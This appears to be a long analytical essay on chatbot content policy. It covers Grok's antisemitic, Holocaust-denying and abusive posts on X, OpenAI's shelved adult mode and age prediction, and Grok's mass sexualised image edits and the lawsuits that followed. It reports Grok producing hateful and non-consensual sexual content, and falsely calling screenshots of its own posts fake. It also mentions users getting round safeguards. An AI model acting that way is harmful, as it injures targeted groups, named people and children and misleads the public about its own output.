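Unlike replies in a private chat, Grok's replies on X reached people who had not asked for them, including Jewish users, who could read what the network's own chatbot said about surnames like theirs. The replies also targeted named people. Grok had tagged an account as Steinberg's that apparently belonged to someone unconnected with the woman in the screenshot, and anyone on X could read the fantasies about Stancil.

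The audience also helped to produce the next post. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, greeted Grok's remarks with "Incredible things are happening". In the comments under his post, a user asked the question about historical figures.

Grok's role on X gave its words some authority. X users had been asking it to settle their arguments for months, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites an analysis of 41,000 public interactions, in which people mostly used Grok to find information, check facts and take part in debates. In one thread in *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of such conversations, a user asked whether a translation of a Hitler speech was accurate, and Grok said it was. Hellman argues that demeaning people takes power as well as contempt, and a chatbot that the network's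 owner promotes as a fact-checker has more of that power than an anonymous troll.

Public replies have advantages too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* also cites research by Caramancion (2026), who found fewer personal attacks when Grok was involved in correcting misinformation than when people corrected each other directly. Anyone could also see Grok's antisemitic posts and search for more, which helps to explain why xAI had to act within a day. A chatbot that replies privately could give the same answers for weeks before anyone complained.

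### Complaints, a court order and government contracts

The quickest legal response came from Turkey, where a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts on 9 July. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts. The authorities objected to insults against President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, not to antisemitism. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison. Grok remained available in the country. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) places the order in a long series of blocks on journalists, opposition politicians and an LGBTQ+ website. The order is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants courts to control hateful output, because the court was protecting a head of state from insults.

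Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Polish minister Krzysztof Gawkowski warned of "a higher level of hate speech, which is controlled by algorithms", according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

In the United States, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Earlier that year, the League had defended Musk over a gesture that many observers compared to a Nazi salute. JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* reports that the League urged AI companies to employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language. This was sensible advice, because the phrase "every damn time" contains no slur, so a filter for offensive words would miss it.

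Within about a week of the posts, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth $200 million, and xAI launched a version called Grok for Government. The company also raised $10 billion that month. Bode and Masnick report on the blog Techdirt that in June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI, arguing that the company's technology supported military operations. The posts gave a buyer good reason to ask how xAI tested Grok's instructions, though they did not prove that Grok was unfit for government work, since a version for officials may never be given a thread full of neo-Nazi posts.

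### Later hateful posts and the French investigation

xAI's revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements, but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It also told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be provoking it.

In November 2025, Grok endorsed claims by a French neo-Nazi with a previous conviction for Holocaust denial and denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to exterminate Jews. The post stayed online for three days and drew more than a million views, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial* (Scottish Legal News). Grok later claimed that screenshots of its words were fake, Israel National News reports. When the Associated Press asked it about Auschwitz that week, its answers appeared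 accurate, so a tester who asked the same questions in a new conversation could have missed the problem.

Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and three government ministers reported the post to prosecutors. The Paris prosecutor's office added it to an existing investigation into X. That investigation now also covers sexualised images made with Grok. Police searched X's offices in February 2026. GBH's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation into child abuse* (2026) lists denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences. Musk did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April, according to Turki's *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (2026).

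The case passed to investigating judges in May. Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called the original inquiry "politically motivated". At the end of August, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still pressing for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

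In March 2026 Grok was found to abuse almost anyone when users asked it for "vulgar" comments. It produced racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism, and falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 fans. Roch Valley Radio's *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Liverpool FC complained, members of parliament questioned an X executive on 9 March, and Sky News reported that X was investigating. DIGIT reported that some similar requests went unanswered, so Grok may have had some limits.

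Grok's posts have also targeted its owner, Musk, which makes it hard to describe Grok as a dependable mouthpiece for him. In August 2026, users provoked Grok into making a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and calling for his murder (InternetUA, *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити*, 2026). In November, it criticised him for associating with a Nazi on X (Landymore, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, 2026).

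### Whether the aim or the execution was at fault

Musk's complaint about other chatbots has some basis. Dai and colleagues found models refusing to repeat neutral Wikipedia text, and OpenAI treats over-refusal as a fault. Someone who asks a chatbot for the strongest case for lower immigration has reason to be annoyed if it lectures them instead.

The evidence of political slant is more mixed. Platformer notes that Musk had shared research placing Grok nearer the centre than its rivals. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator known as Roon, who argued that chatbots drift towards left-liberal views because they imitate the authoritative tone of news articles and Wikipedia. But the New York Times also tested a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial prompts. Its answers were much more neutral than the public version's, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The prompts were meant to correct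 a bias, but they seem to have introduced one in the answers to those 41 questions.

Cooper thinks the aim itself was the problem. One of his experts, Andreas Schou, argues that models link being anti-woke with being a Nazi because the two are statistically close in their training text. This seems too strong if it means that no company could build a conservative chatbot without also making it bigoted, since the private Grok reportedly did not behave like the public one. Roon thinks that examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions could overcome the difficulty, though it would take thousands of them and great care. Mowshowitz agrees that the failure was avoidable.

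xAI took a quicker route. It changed the instructions of a chatbot that posted in public, over a holiday weekend and two months after the last such failure. Within four days of the posts it had run experiments that, by its own account, identified the lines responsible, and it could have run the same experiments before the update. Even a few questions about Jewish surnames would have been a reasonable test, just as Scatter Lab should have asked Luda about lesbians.

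The wording also expressed the aim poorly. An instruction to report well-supported findings even if they upset people accepts offence for the sake of accuracy. The retired line about people who are politically correct comes close to making it a goal to offend them, and a model can do that without saying anything true. The July posts therefore count against how xAI pursued a less restricted chatbot, not against wanting one that refuses less or argues both sides.

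The March posts are harder to excuse as poor execution, because users asked for crude abuse and got it, which is the purpose of a chatbot with no limits on offensiveness. Two football fans might enjoy such abuse in private, but these posts were on a public network where bereaved families could read them, and falsely assigning blame for 97 deaths is not a matter of taste. A provider can let a chatbot argue bluntly about immigration and swear on request while keeping a fixed rule against attacks on religious groups, as OpenAI did in 2025.

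## ChatGPT's cancelled adult mode and the case for adult access

People on X saw Grok's insults without asking for them, but an adult who requests an explicit story in a private chat is usually its only reader. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would soon write such stories for verified adults. OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice, then put it on hold in March 2026 without setting a new date. It would mainly have lifted the rule against explicit erotica, at first only for text.

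### From the promise to the hold

After OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". A user in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* quotes the company as saying it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore but would draw "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. As late as August 2025, Altman told the podcaster Cleo Abram that a "sex bot avatar" would "juice growth" and that OpenAI had resisted the temptation, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

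Two months later, on 14 October, Altman announced "erotica for verified adults", to arrive in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes him explaining that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban expected the plan to "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reports that he also compared the plan to R-rated films, which American cinemas restrict by age.

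OpenAI did not release adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, now expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gizbot's *ChatGPT Adult Mode Reportedly Launching in First Quarter of 2026*. In early March the company postponed it again in favour of "higher priority" work. A spokesperson said that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, "but getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026).

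OpenAI has therefore never formally cancelled adult mode, but nothing suggests a revival. In early September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The October revision of the Model Spec made no reported change to the erotica rule.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI said it shelved adult mode to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises other reasons reported by the Financial Times, including problems with training. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it unexpectedly hard to make them write explicit material reliably. When they trained the models on data that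 included such material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

Some answers from Pathmanathan and Huang's small models stayed safe even after the researchers switched off the rule on sexual content. OpenAI had a related problem that is worse for a provider. It wanted to allow sexual content involving consenting adults and still block abuse, but its training changed how the model handled all sexual content at once.

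OpenAI's own advisers also objected. The company had set up an expert council on wellbeing and AI in October 2025, hours before Altman's announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the council unanimously opposed the mode in January. Members feared emotional dependence and expected minors to get access. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach" at a time when several families were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT.

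Some OpenAI staff could not see how erotica served the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, spoke out against the mode and later lost her job. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because she opposed the mode.

Investors doubted that a product with "relatively small upside" was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. They had just watched Grok generate sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). OpenAI also appeared to be preparing to go public. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), the law scholar Gus Hurwitz sees the retreat as "a pure business decision", like OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora the same week.

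The order of events partly supports Hurwitz. OpenAI had told its council that it would go ahead despite the unanimous objection, so the advisers' view alone did not stop it. The training problems and the investors' doubts probably mattered more. But there can be good ethical reasons to cancel a product even when a company cancels it for commercial ones, and the merits of adult access don't depend on why OpenAI cancelled the mode.

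### Mill, Feinberg and a company's right to decline

The simplest defence of adult access is Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", and he excluded children from the principle. If a forty-year-old woman asks for an explicit story about two invented people and reads it alone, it is hard to name anyone else the story harms.

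Other people may hate the thought of her reading it. Feinberg considered offence that comes only from knowing that something happens in private, and concluded that it cannot justify a criminal ban. The offended people have not had to see anything, and if their disgust were enough, any majority could outlaw whatever a minority did in private.

These are arguments against coercion, but OpenAI wasn't coercing anybody. A publisher who turns down an erotic novel leaves the author free to try elsewhere, and a chatbot provider can likewise decline to produce content it objects to. Altman's remark about the moral police blurs the difference between stopping people from doing something and declining to write a story for them. Evelyn Douek made a similar distinction between hosting troubling content and producing it.

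Mill would not have stopped there, because he feared social pressure as well as the law. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to Axios, and many other products run on OpenAI's models. If the same few investors and payment companies make every large provider wary of sexual content, adults can lose access to a kind of writing even though no parliament voted to restrict it. This is a good reason to expect a provider to explain its limits and keep them narrow, but it is far from enough to establish a right to make OpenAI write erotica.

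Altman's comparison with films supports an age limit better than it supports the product. Cinemas check ages but show everyone the same film, whereas a chatbot adapts what it writes to one person's tastes and may remember them the next day. This personalization is what worried the council.

### Novelists, patients and people who go elsewhere

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT should write a love scene without explicit detail. That is enough for many novels, but not all. In 1960 a London jury acquitted Penguin Books of obscenity for publishing *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, in which D. H. Lawrence expressed much of his view of class and marriage through the explicit scenes. Novelists' ability to write their own sex scenes is not a good reason for ChatGPT to refuse, since it helps them with dialogue they could also write themselves.

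Sexual health is a weaker argument for adult mode than it seems, because OpenAI's rules already allow factual answers. Filters may still block legitimate questions, since a woman asking why sex hurts after childbirth or a man asking about erections after prostate surgery uses many of the same words as someone who wants erotica. Better filters would fix this, whereas an adult mode wouldn't help teenagers, who also need accurate answers about sex.

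Adult mode would also leave the unequal effects of over-refusal in place. Audits have found that some filters are too quick to flag text about people's identities. Such a filter might block a story about two women's first date but allow the same story about a man and a woman. Adult mode would let the first writer get her story, but only if she proved her age, which the second writer wouldn't have to do.

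Defenders of access also argue that when a chatbot refuses a request, people go to less careful services. Many alternatives exist. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. xAI sells a sexualised companion called Ani, and Grok has a "spicy" mode with looser limits on sexual imagery.

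These figures show that the market is growing, but they don't show that ChatGPT's refusals contribute to that growth. Some people who get a refusal will do something else instead of switching to another chatbot. Because so many people use ChatGPT, a launch could also introduce erotic chat to people who would never have looked for it. A survey of users whom ChatGPT had turned down would be better evidence than market share. The argument also works only if OpenAI's version would be safer than the alternatives, and OpenAI could not be sure of that in March 2026 because its models drifted into incest content.

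### Emotional dependence

People can become attached to a chatbot without any erotica. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users mourned lost friendships and romances, and almost six thousand signed a petition to keep the old model. OpenAI's employees worried that sexual content would add to this attachment. According to The Decoder, they warned of compulsive use, requests for increasingly extreme material, and chats that crowd out real relationships.

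A follower of Mill can reply that adults are also free to ruin themselves with drink or gambling, and that most countries regulate these without banning them. But Mill made an exception for the people who sell such things. He thought a dealer's interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restrictions on dealers which would otherwise infringe liberty. OpenAI is in a similar position, as Altman's own phrase about juicing growth implies. The company earns more if users keep coming back, and a lonely user may be the one who comes back most.

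This objection applies much more strongly to some products than to others. A writer who asks for one explicit scene is at little risk of dependence. The risk is higher for someone who spends every night talking to the same affectionate character, which remembers their divorce and asks them not to leave, even if the character never mentions sex. A provider could therefore allow explicit fiction while limiting the features that build attachment. OpenAI already has such limits for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the updated under-18 principles rule out romantic talk, any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, and replies that lead a teenager to rely on it emotionally. Adults could have milder limits by default and be able to switch them off.

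Nobody yet knows how much erotic chat harms adults, or whether it benefits some of them. The allegations about suicide in the lawsuits against OpenAI do not establish what effects a sexual mode would have. OpenAI's decision to study the question first was reasonable, but the company promised "long-term research" without publishing a plan or deadline, which also makes the subject easy to drop.

### Real people and contempt for groups

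The defence of private erotica is that the reader asked for it, nobody else has to see it and the characters do not exist. The last point no longer holds when a character is a real person. If a man asks for an explicit story about a named colleague, she has not agreed to appear in it, and he can send it to the whole office in seconds. A convincing fake image would usually do her more damage, but people can also mistake a written account of an affair for the truth. OpenAI kept its ban on deepfakes throughout its plans for adult mode, and the reasons for that ban also apply to much sexual writing about real people.

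A provider cannot know what the man will do with the story, so it cannot rely on the argument some people would make that a story he never shows anyone is no worse than a daydream. His interest in having that particular woman in the story is slight next to her interest in staying out of it, and he can have an invented colleague instead.

Group abuse is harder to defend on grounds of privacy than erotica is. If an adult asks for a page calling Muslims vermin and reads it alone, Mill and Feinberg give much the same answer as they do for erotica, at least about punishing the reader. But the page is about real people who have not consented, and it is more useful for sharing with others than for private reading. Power also matters on Hellman's account, because a company that supplies contempt to anyone who asks has more standing than a single bigot. OpenAI's fixed rule against hateful content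 is compatible with all of the arguments for adult mode, since an adult's freedom to read something doesn't oblige a company to write it. Defenders of erotica need a stronger premise than "the user is an adult" to extend their case to racial abuse.

Erotica can itself be contemptuous. In the 1980s the feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin argued that pornography is a form of sex discrimination because it makes women's subordination sexually exciting. Indianapolis passed a law based on their idea, which a federal appeals court struck down in 1985. The judges accepted that such depictions tend to perpetuate subordination, but held that the government may not ban speech for the view of women it expresses.

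A provider is free to adopt a restriction that the city could not. MacKinnon and Dworkin's argument is a reason to keep the hateful-content rule in an adult mode, though not to reject every explicit scene, since plenty of erotica treats both people as equals. A story whose whole appeal is the worthlessness of Asian women would break the rule even though the sex in it would be allowed. Models would have to distinguish that story from one in which two characters agree to play at dominance, and they will get some of those cases wrong.

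### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

Adult mode needed age assurance, which means estimating or verifying whether a user is an adult. A month before Altman's promise, OpenAI had said it was building an age-prediction system (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, 2025). OpenAI began the system's general release in January 2026 and kept it in place after shelving adult mode.

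OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, based on how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. If the user may be under 18, or the estimate is too uncertain, ChatGPT restricts gore, sexual or romantic role play and several other kinds of content. Adults restricted by mistake can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company.

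This only estimates age, which is weaker than the "verified adults" of Altman's announcement. Verification would mean checking a passport, bank record or something similar for everyone who wanted erotica. Adult mode would also have been off by default, which protects people who do not want to come across explicit material. It protects minors less, because teenagers who want erotica would switch it on.

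Reports of the system's accuracy differ. The Decoder says it had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, which it takes to mean that one user in ten could end up in the wrong group. The figures measure different things, because a system that misjudges one user in ten overall could still let through almost no minors if nearly all its mistakes are about adults. The 12% figure matters more for erotica because it measures how often minors are mistaken for adults.

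ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, of whom about 100 million were under 18. At a 12% error rate, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI has not published the share of adults it mistakes for minors, so the 5% in the middle row below is invented, as are all the percentages in the other two rows.

| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
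| Looser | 25 million (25%) | 8 million (1%) |
| Middle | 12 million (12%) | 40 million (5%) |
| Stricter | 4 million (4%) | 120 million (15%) |

The rows differ because an age model gives each account a score for how likely the user is to be a minor, and the provider chooses the score above which an account gets the teen limits. Lowering that threshold applies the limits to more minors, but also to more adults who use ChatGPT as teenagers do, such as a student teacher who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon.

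Each step to a stricter threshold blocks more adults for every additional minor it keeps out. Moving from the looser threshold to the middle one keeps out another 13 million minors and blocks 32 million more adults, or about two and a half adults for each minor. The next step keeps out 8 million more minors and blocks 80 million more adults, or ten for each minor. At the strictest setting, more than half of the people in teen mode would be adults.

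Whether ten adults is too many depends on what they lose. If they lose only erotica, and can regain access with a selfie, most people would probably accept that. But the teen limits also cover violent role play and gore, so ChatGPT may no longer help an adult mistaken for a teenager write a war novel. The 12 million figure also overstates how many minors would read erotica, since many would never switch the mode on. A large share of the 12 million are presumably 17 rather than 13, because older teenagers are harder to tell from adults.

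The second check matters as much as the threshold, and its effect depends on who has to take it. When only blocked users take the selfie test, it gives minors another way in. If 1% of the 88 million minors caught by the middle threshold fooled the test, 880,000 would join the 12 million the threshold misses. When everyone who wants erotica must take the test, it keeps out some of the minors the threshold misses. If it wrongly passed one minor in ten, the 12 million would fall to 1.2 million, provided the two systems made unrelated mistakes. They probably would not, because a 17-year-old who writes like an adult may well look like one. Even so, a second check for everyone would protect children more than a small change in the threshold, and it comes closer to what Altman promised.

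### Different rules for different users

Once a provider has decided who is an adult, it still needs a model that behaves differently for adults and minors. Pathmanathan and Huang designed a network that could do this by adjusting a single model to whichever rules apply. With every rule on, 97.6% of their larger model's answers were safe, slightly more than with a separately fine-tuned model. The network also worked when they switched off two rules together, a combination not used in training.

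Their switches control whole categories, however, and OpenAI had difficulty with a boundary inside one category. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, comes closer to addressing that problem. It presents a reward model, which scores answers so that fine-tuning can favour the better ones. Most reward models apply a single standard of safety, but this one takes a written policy as input along with the conversation and scores the answer under that policy.

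To create training examples with different degrees of strictness, Jiang and colleagues had a language model list the kinds of violation within a category, such as severed body parts within violence, and rank them by severity. The model then wrote pairs of policies, one of which forbade more than the other. The policies were not always as strict or as lenient as intended, so the researchers kept a pair only if they could be statistically confident that the stricter policy flagged more than 95% of the answers that the looser one flagged. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85 were in the right order.

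The finished model scored 94.6% on one test of unfamiliar policies and 75.8% on another, on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The lower score suggests that the model is not reliable enough on its own for a provider that wants to allow explicit scenes between adults but ban all incest. Such a provider can tolerate few mistakes at that boundary and would need separate filters behind the model.

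OpenAI now runs a version of this arrangement for younger users. Since August 2026 it has automatically placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or it estimates that they are under 18. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the teen version and called it an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said that it "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old version in alerting parents, avoiding acting like a friend and helping with schoolwork. None of these areas involves erotica, but the findings show that accurately estimating a child's age achieves little if the rules for children barely change the replies.

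### Privacy and the law on age checks

Age prediction analyses every user's habits, including those of people who would never ask for erotica. Identity checks affect fewer people but collect more sensitive information, and they can tie a face to a record of sexual fantasies. Soon after OpenAI released its age-prediction system, adults placed in teen mode complained that getting out of it invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

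Their worry was reasonable, since in October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. Providers can lower the risk by having an outside company check the document, report only that the user is over 18, and then delete it. France's standard for pornography sites goes further and requires them to offer a method that doesn't reveal to the checker which site the person wants to visit. A chatbot provider would still hold the conversations, which many users would find more embarrassing than their identity documents.

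The US Supreme Court made it easier for states to require age checks in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The law makes commercial websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep such material from children, that proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Texas therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought Texas should have to show that no less restrictive method would work as well, partly because adults must identify themselves to a website to see material they may want to keep private.

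The ruling concerns what a state may demand and gives no one a right to a chatbot that writes erotica. A site devoted to sexual chatbots might well pass the one-third mark, but ChatGPT, which people use largely for work, study and everyday questions, almost certainly would not. A general-purpose chatbot with an adult mode is therefore a poor fit for a law written for pornography sites, even if it could produce as much explicit text in a day as any of those sites.

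Other laws also have gaps around text. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires strong age checks from services that publish pornography but exempts material that consists only of words, which is what OpenAI planned to launch with. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written story about two adults does not clearly fall into either category.

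SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It therefore addresses the council's fear about vulnerable users more directly than its fear about teenagers reading erotica. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill, the GUARD Act, which would have barred minors from AI companions. It would also have required chatbot companies to verify every user's age, including adults who only wanted help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

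California's approach spares adults that, but an operator's duties towards minors depend on what it knows. OpenAI estimates its users' ages, so it may struggle to deny knowing that an account belongs to a child. A smaller service that never asks users their age knows less, so it may owe minors less under SB 243.

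## Grok's sexualised images and the dispute over blaming users

From 29 December 2025, xAI let people on X ask Grok to edit photographs of anyone, and many asked it to undress women and sometimes children. xAI says the people who make such requests are the wrongdoers, and it has sued at least three of them. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued xAI in November 2026, arguing that it had chosen weak safeguards.

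### How the images appeared on X

Users needed no technical skill. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*, they could enter a request under any photo on X. If a woman posted a picture of herself at a wedding, a stranger could reply, tagging Grok and writing "put her in a bikini". Grok would then post the altered picture publicly, so her friends might see it before she did. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* notes that the targets were mainly women and girls.

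Musk helped publicise the feature. On 31 December he shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the flood of sexualised images from that post. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that he also reposted pictures of other people in bikinis, including Bill Gates.

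xAI had sold Grok as less inhibited than its competitors since the beginning. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes its early promise to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". A press release for the later "spicy mode", cited by the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, presented it as expanding creative freedom in AI video. Virginia's lawsuit says xAI built the mode to produce nudity. The strangers in X's threads did not need spicy mode, but it shows that sexual imagery was already part of Grok's appeal.

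### How many images there were

The best-known estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful content online. Grok produced 4.6 million images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to about 8 January. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000, classified them with the help of AI, and scaled up the results.

| Kind of image | Number in sample | Share of sample | Estimated total on X |
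|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, showing adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, probably showing children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The first total averages about 190 images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That is nearly twice Tay's posting rate.

The totals are less exact than they look. Sampling error matters little for the larger one, which it could shift by about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them, which is compatible with a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter even more. If fifty of the 101 images actually showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about half, and if the analysis missed some images of children, the estimate would be too low.

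CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images may include some made with consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had agreed. The total could include Musk's picture of himself. CCDH's figure of 23,000 is an estimate of how many sexualised images appeared to show children. Vergnolle treats it as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images, but whether an image meets the legal definition of abuse material is a separate question.

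The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of Grok's posts. Most of the gap between this estimate and CCDH's arises because CCDH also counted men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was just under two million, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. In a third study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women, or about 43% of all the images. The three studies' figures for women are therefore fairly close, even though they defined their categories differently.

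### What xAI restricted, and when

xAI first limited the feature on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), when it restricted image generation and editing on X to paying users. On 14 January it added technical limits meant to stop Grok from undressing real people. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still did so. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok that month. When CCDH checked the sexualised images of children in its sample, 29% were still online.

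The paywall did some good, because it reduced the number of people who could make the images and gave xAI payment details for those who did. But xAI was now charging for a tool it knew people were abusing. According to Virginia's lawsuit, the change "simply made that generation profitable".

### The case against the users

In early January, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On this view, Grok is a tool, and the user who prompts it is responsible for the image.

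On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that the man broke its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and that he designed his prompts to defeat its safeguards. He was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI asked for damages and a permanent court order against him. By late November it had brought at least three such federal suits, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

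There are good reasons to hold users responsible. A man who asks for a sexual picture of a colleague chose her and knows that she has not agreed to it, information the model usually lacks. British law treats him as an offender in his own right. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, noted that from 6 February it would be unlawful to create or request such an image without consent. If penalties applied only to companies, users like him would go unpunished for something they did deliberately.

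xAI also says that it did its part. In a statement on the states' lawsuits, it said that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police.

### The case against xAI

Virginia and Oregon filed similar suits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, X, xAI and related companies. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, says weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" and alleges that xAI removed industry-standard ones to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users.

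Part of his evidence is the system prompt that xAI published, which instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reports that the same rules also forbade Grok to help anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material, and ranked that ban, which the quotations omit, above every other instruction.

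Assuming good intent is also a sensible way to avoid over-refusal in many conversations. Adults call each other "girls", and a chatbot that treated every mention of a teenager as suspicious would be no use to a parent or teacher. But assuming good intent is a poor approach to requests for sexual pictures of real people. Wrongly complying may create an abuse image of a child, which is far worse than wrongly denying a user a picture, so Grok should have refused whenever age or consent was in doubt.

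The states are suing under consumer-protection laws, so they can win without proving that xAI, rather than the user, created any image. Virginia's central claim is that the companies misled the public about the safeguards they had put in place and enforced. It calls X's January statements about the new limits "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. It also says the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits.

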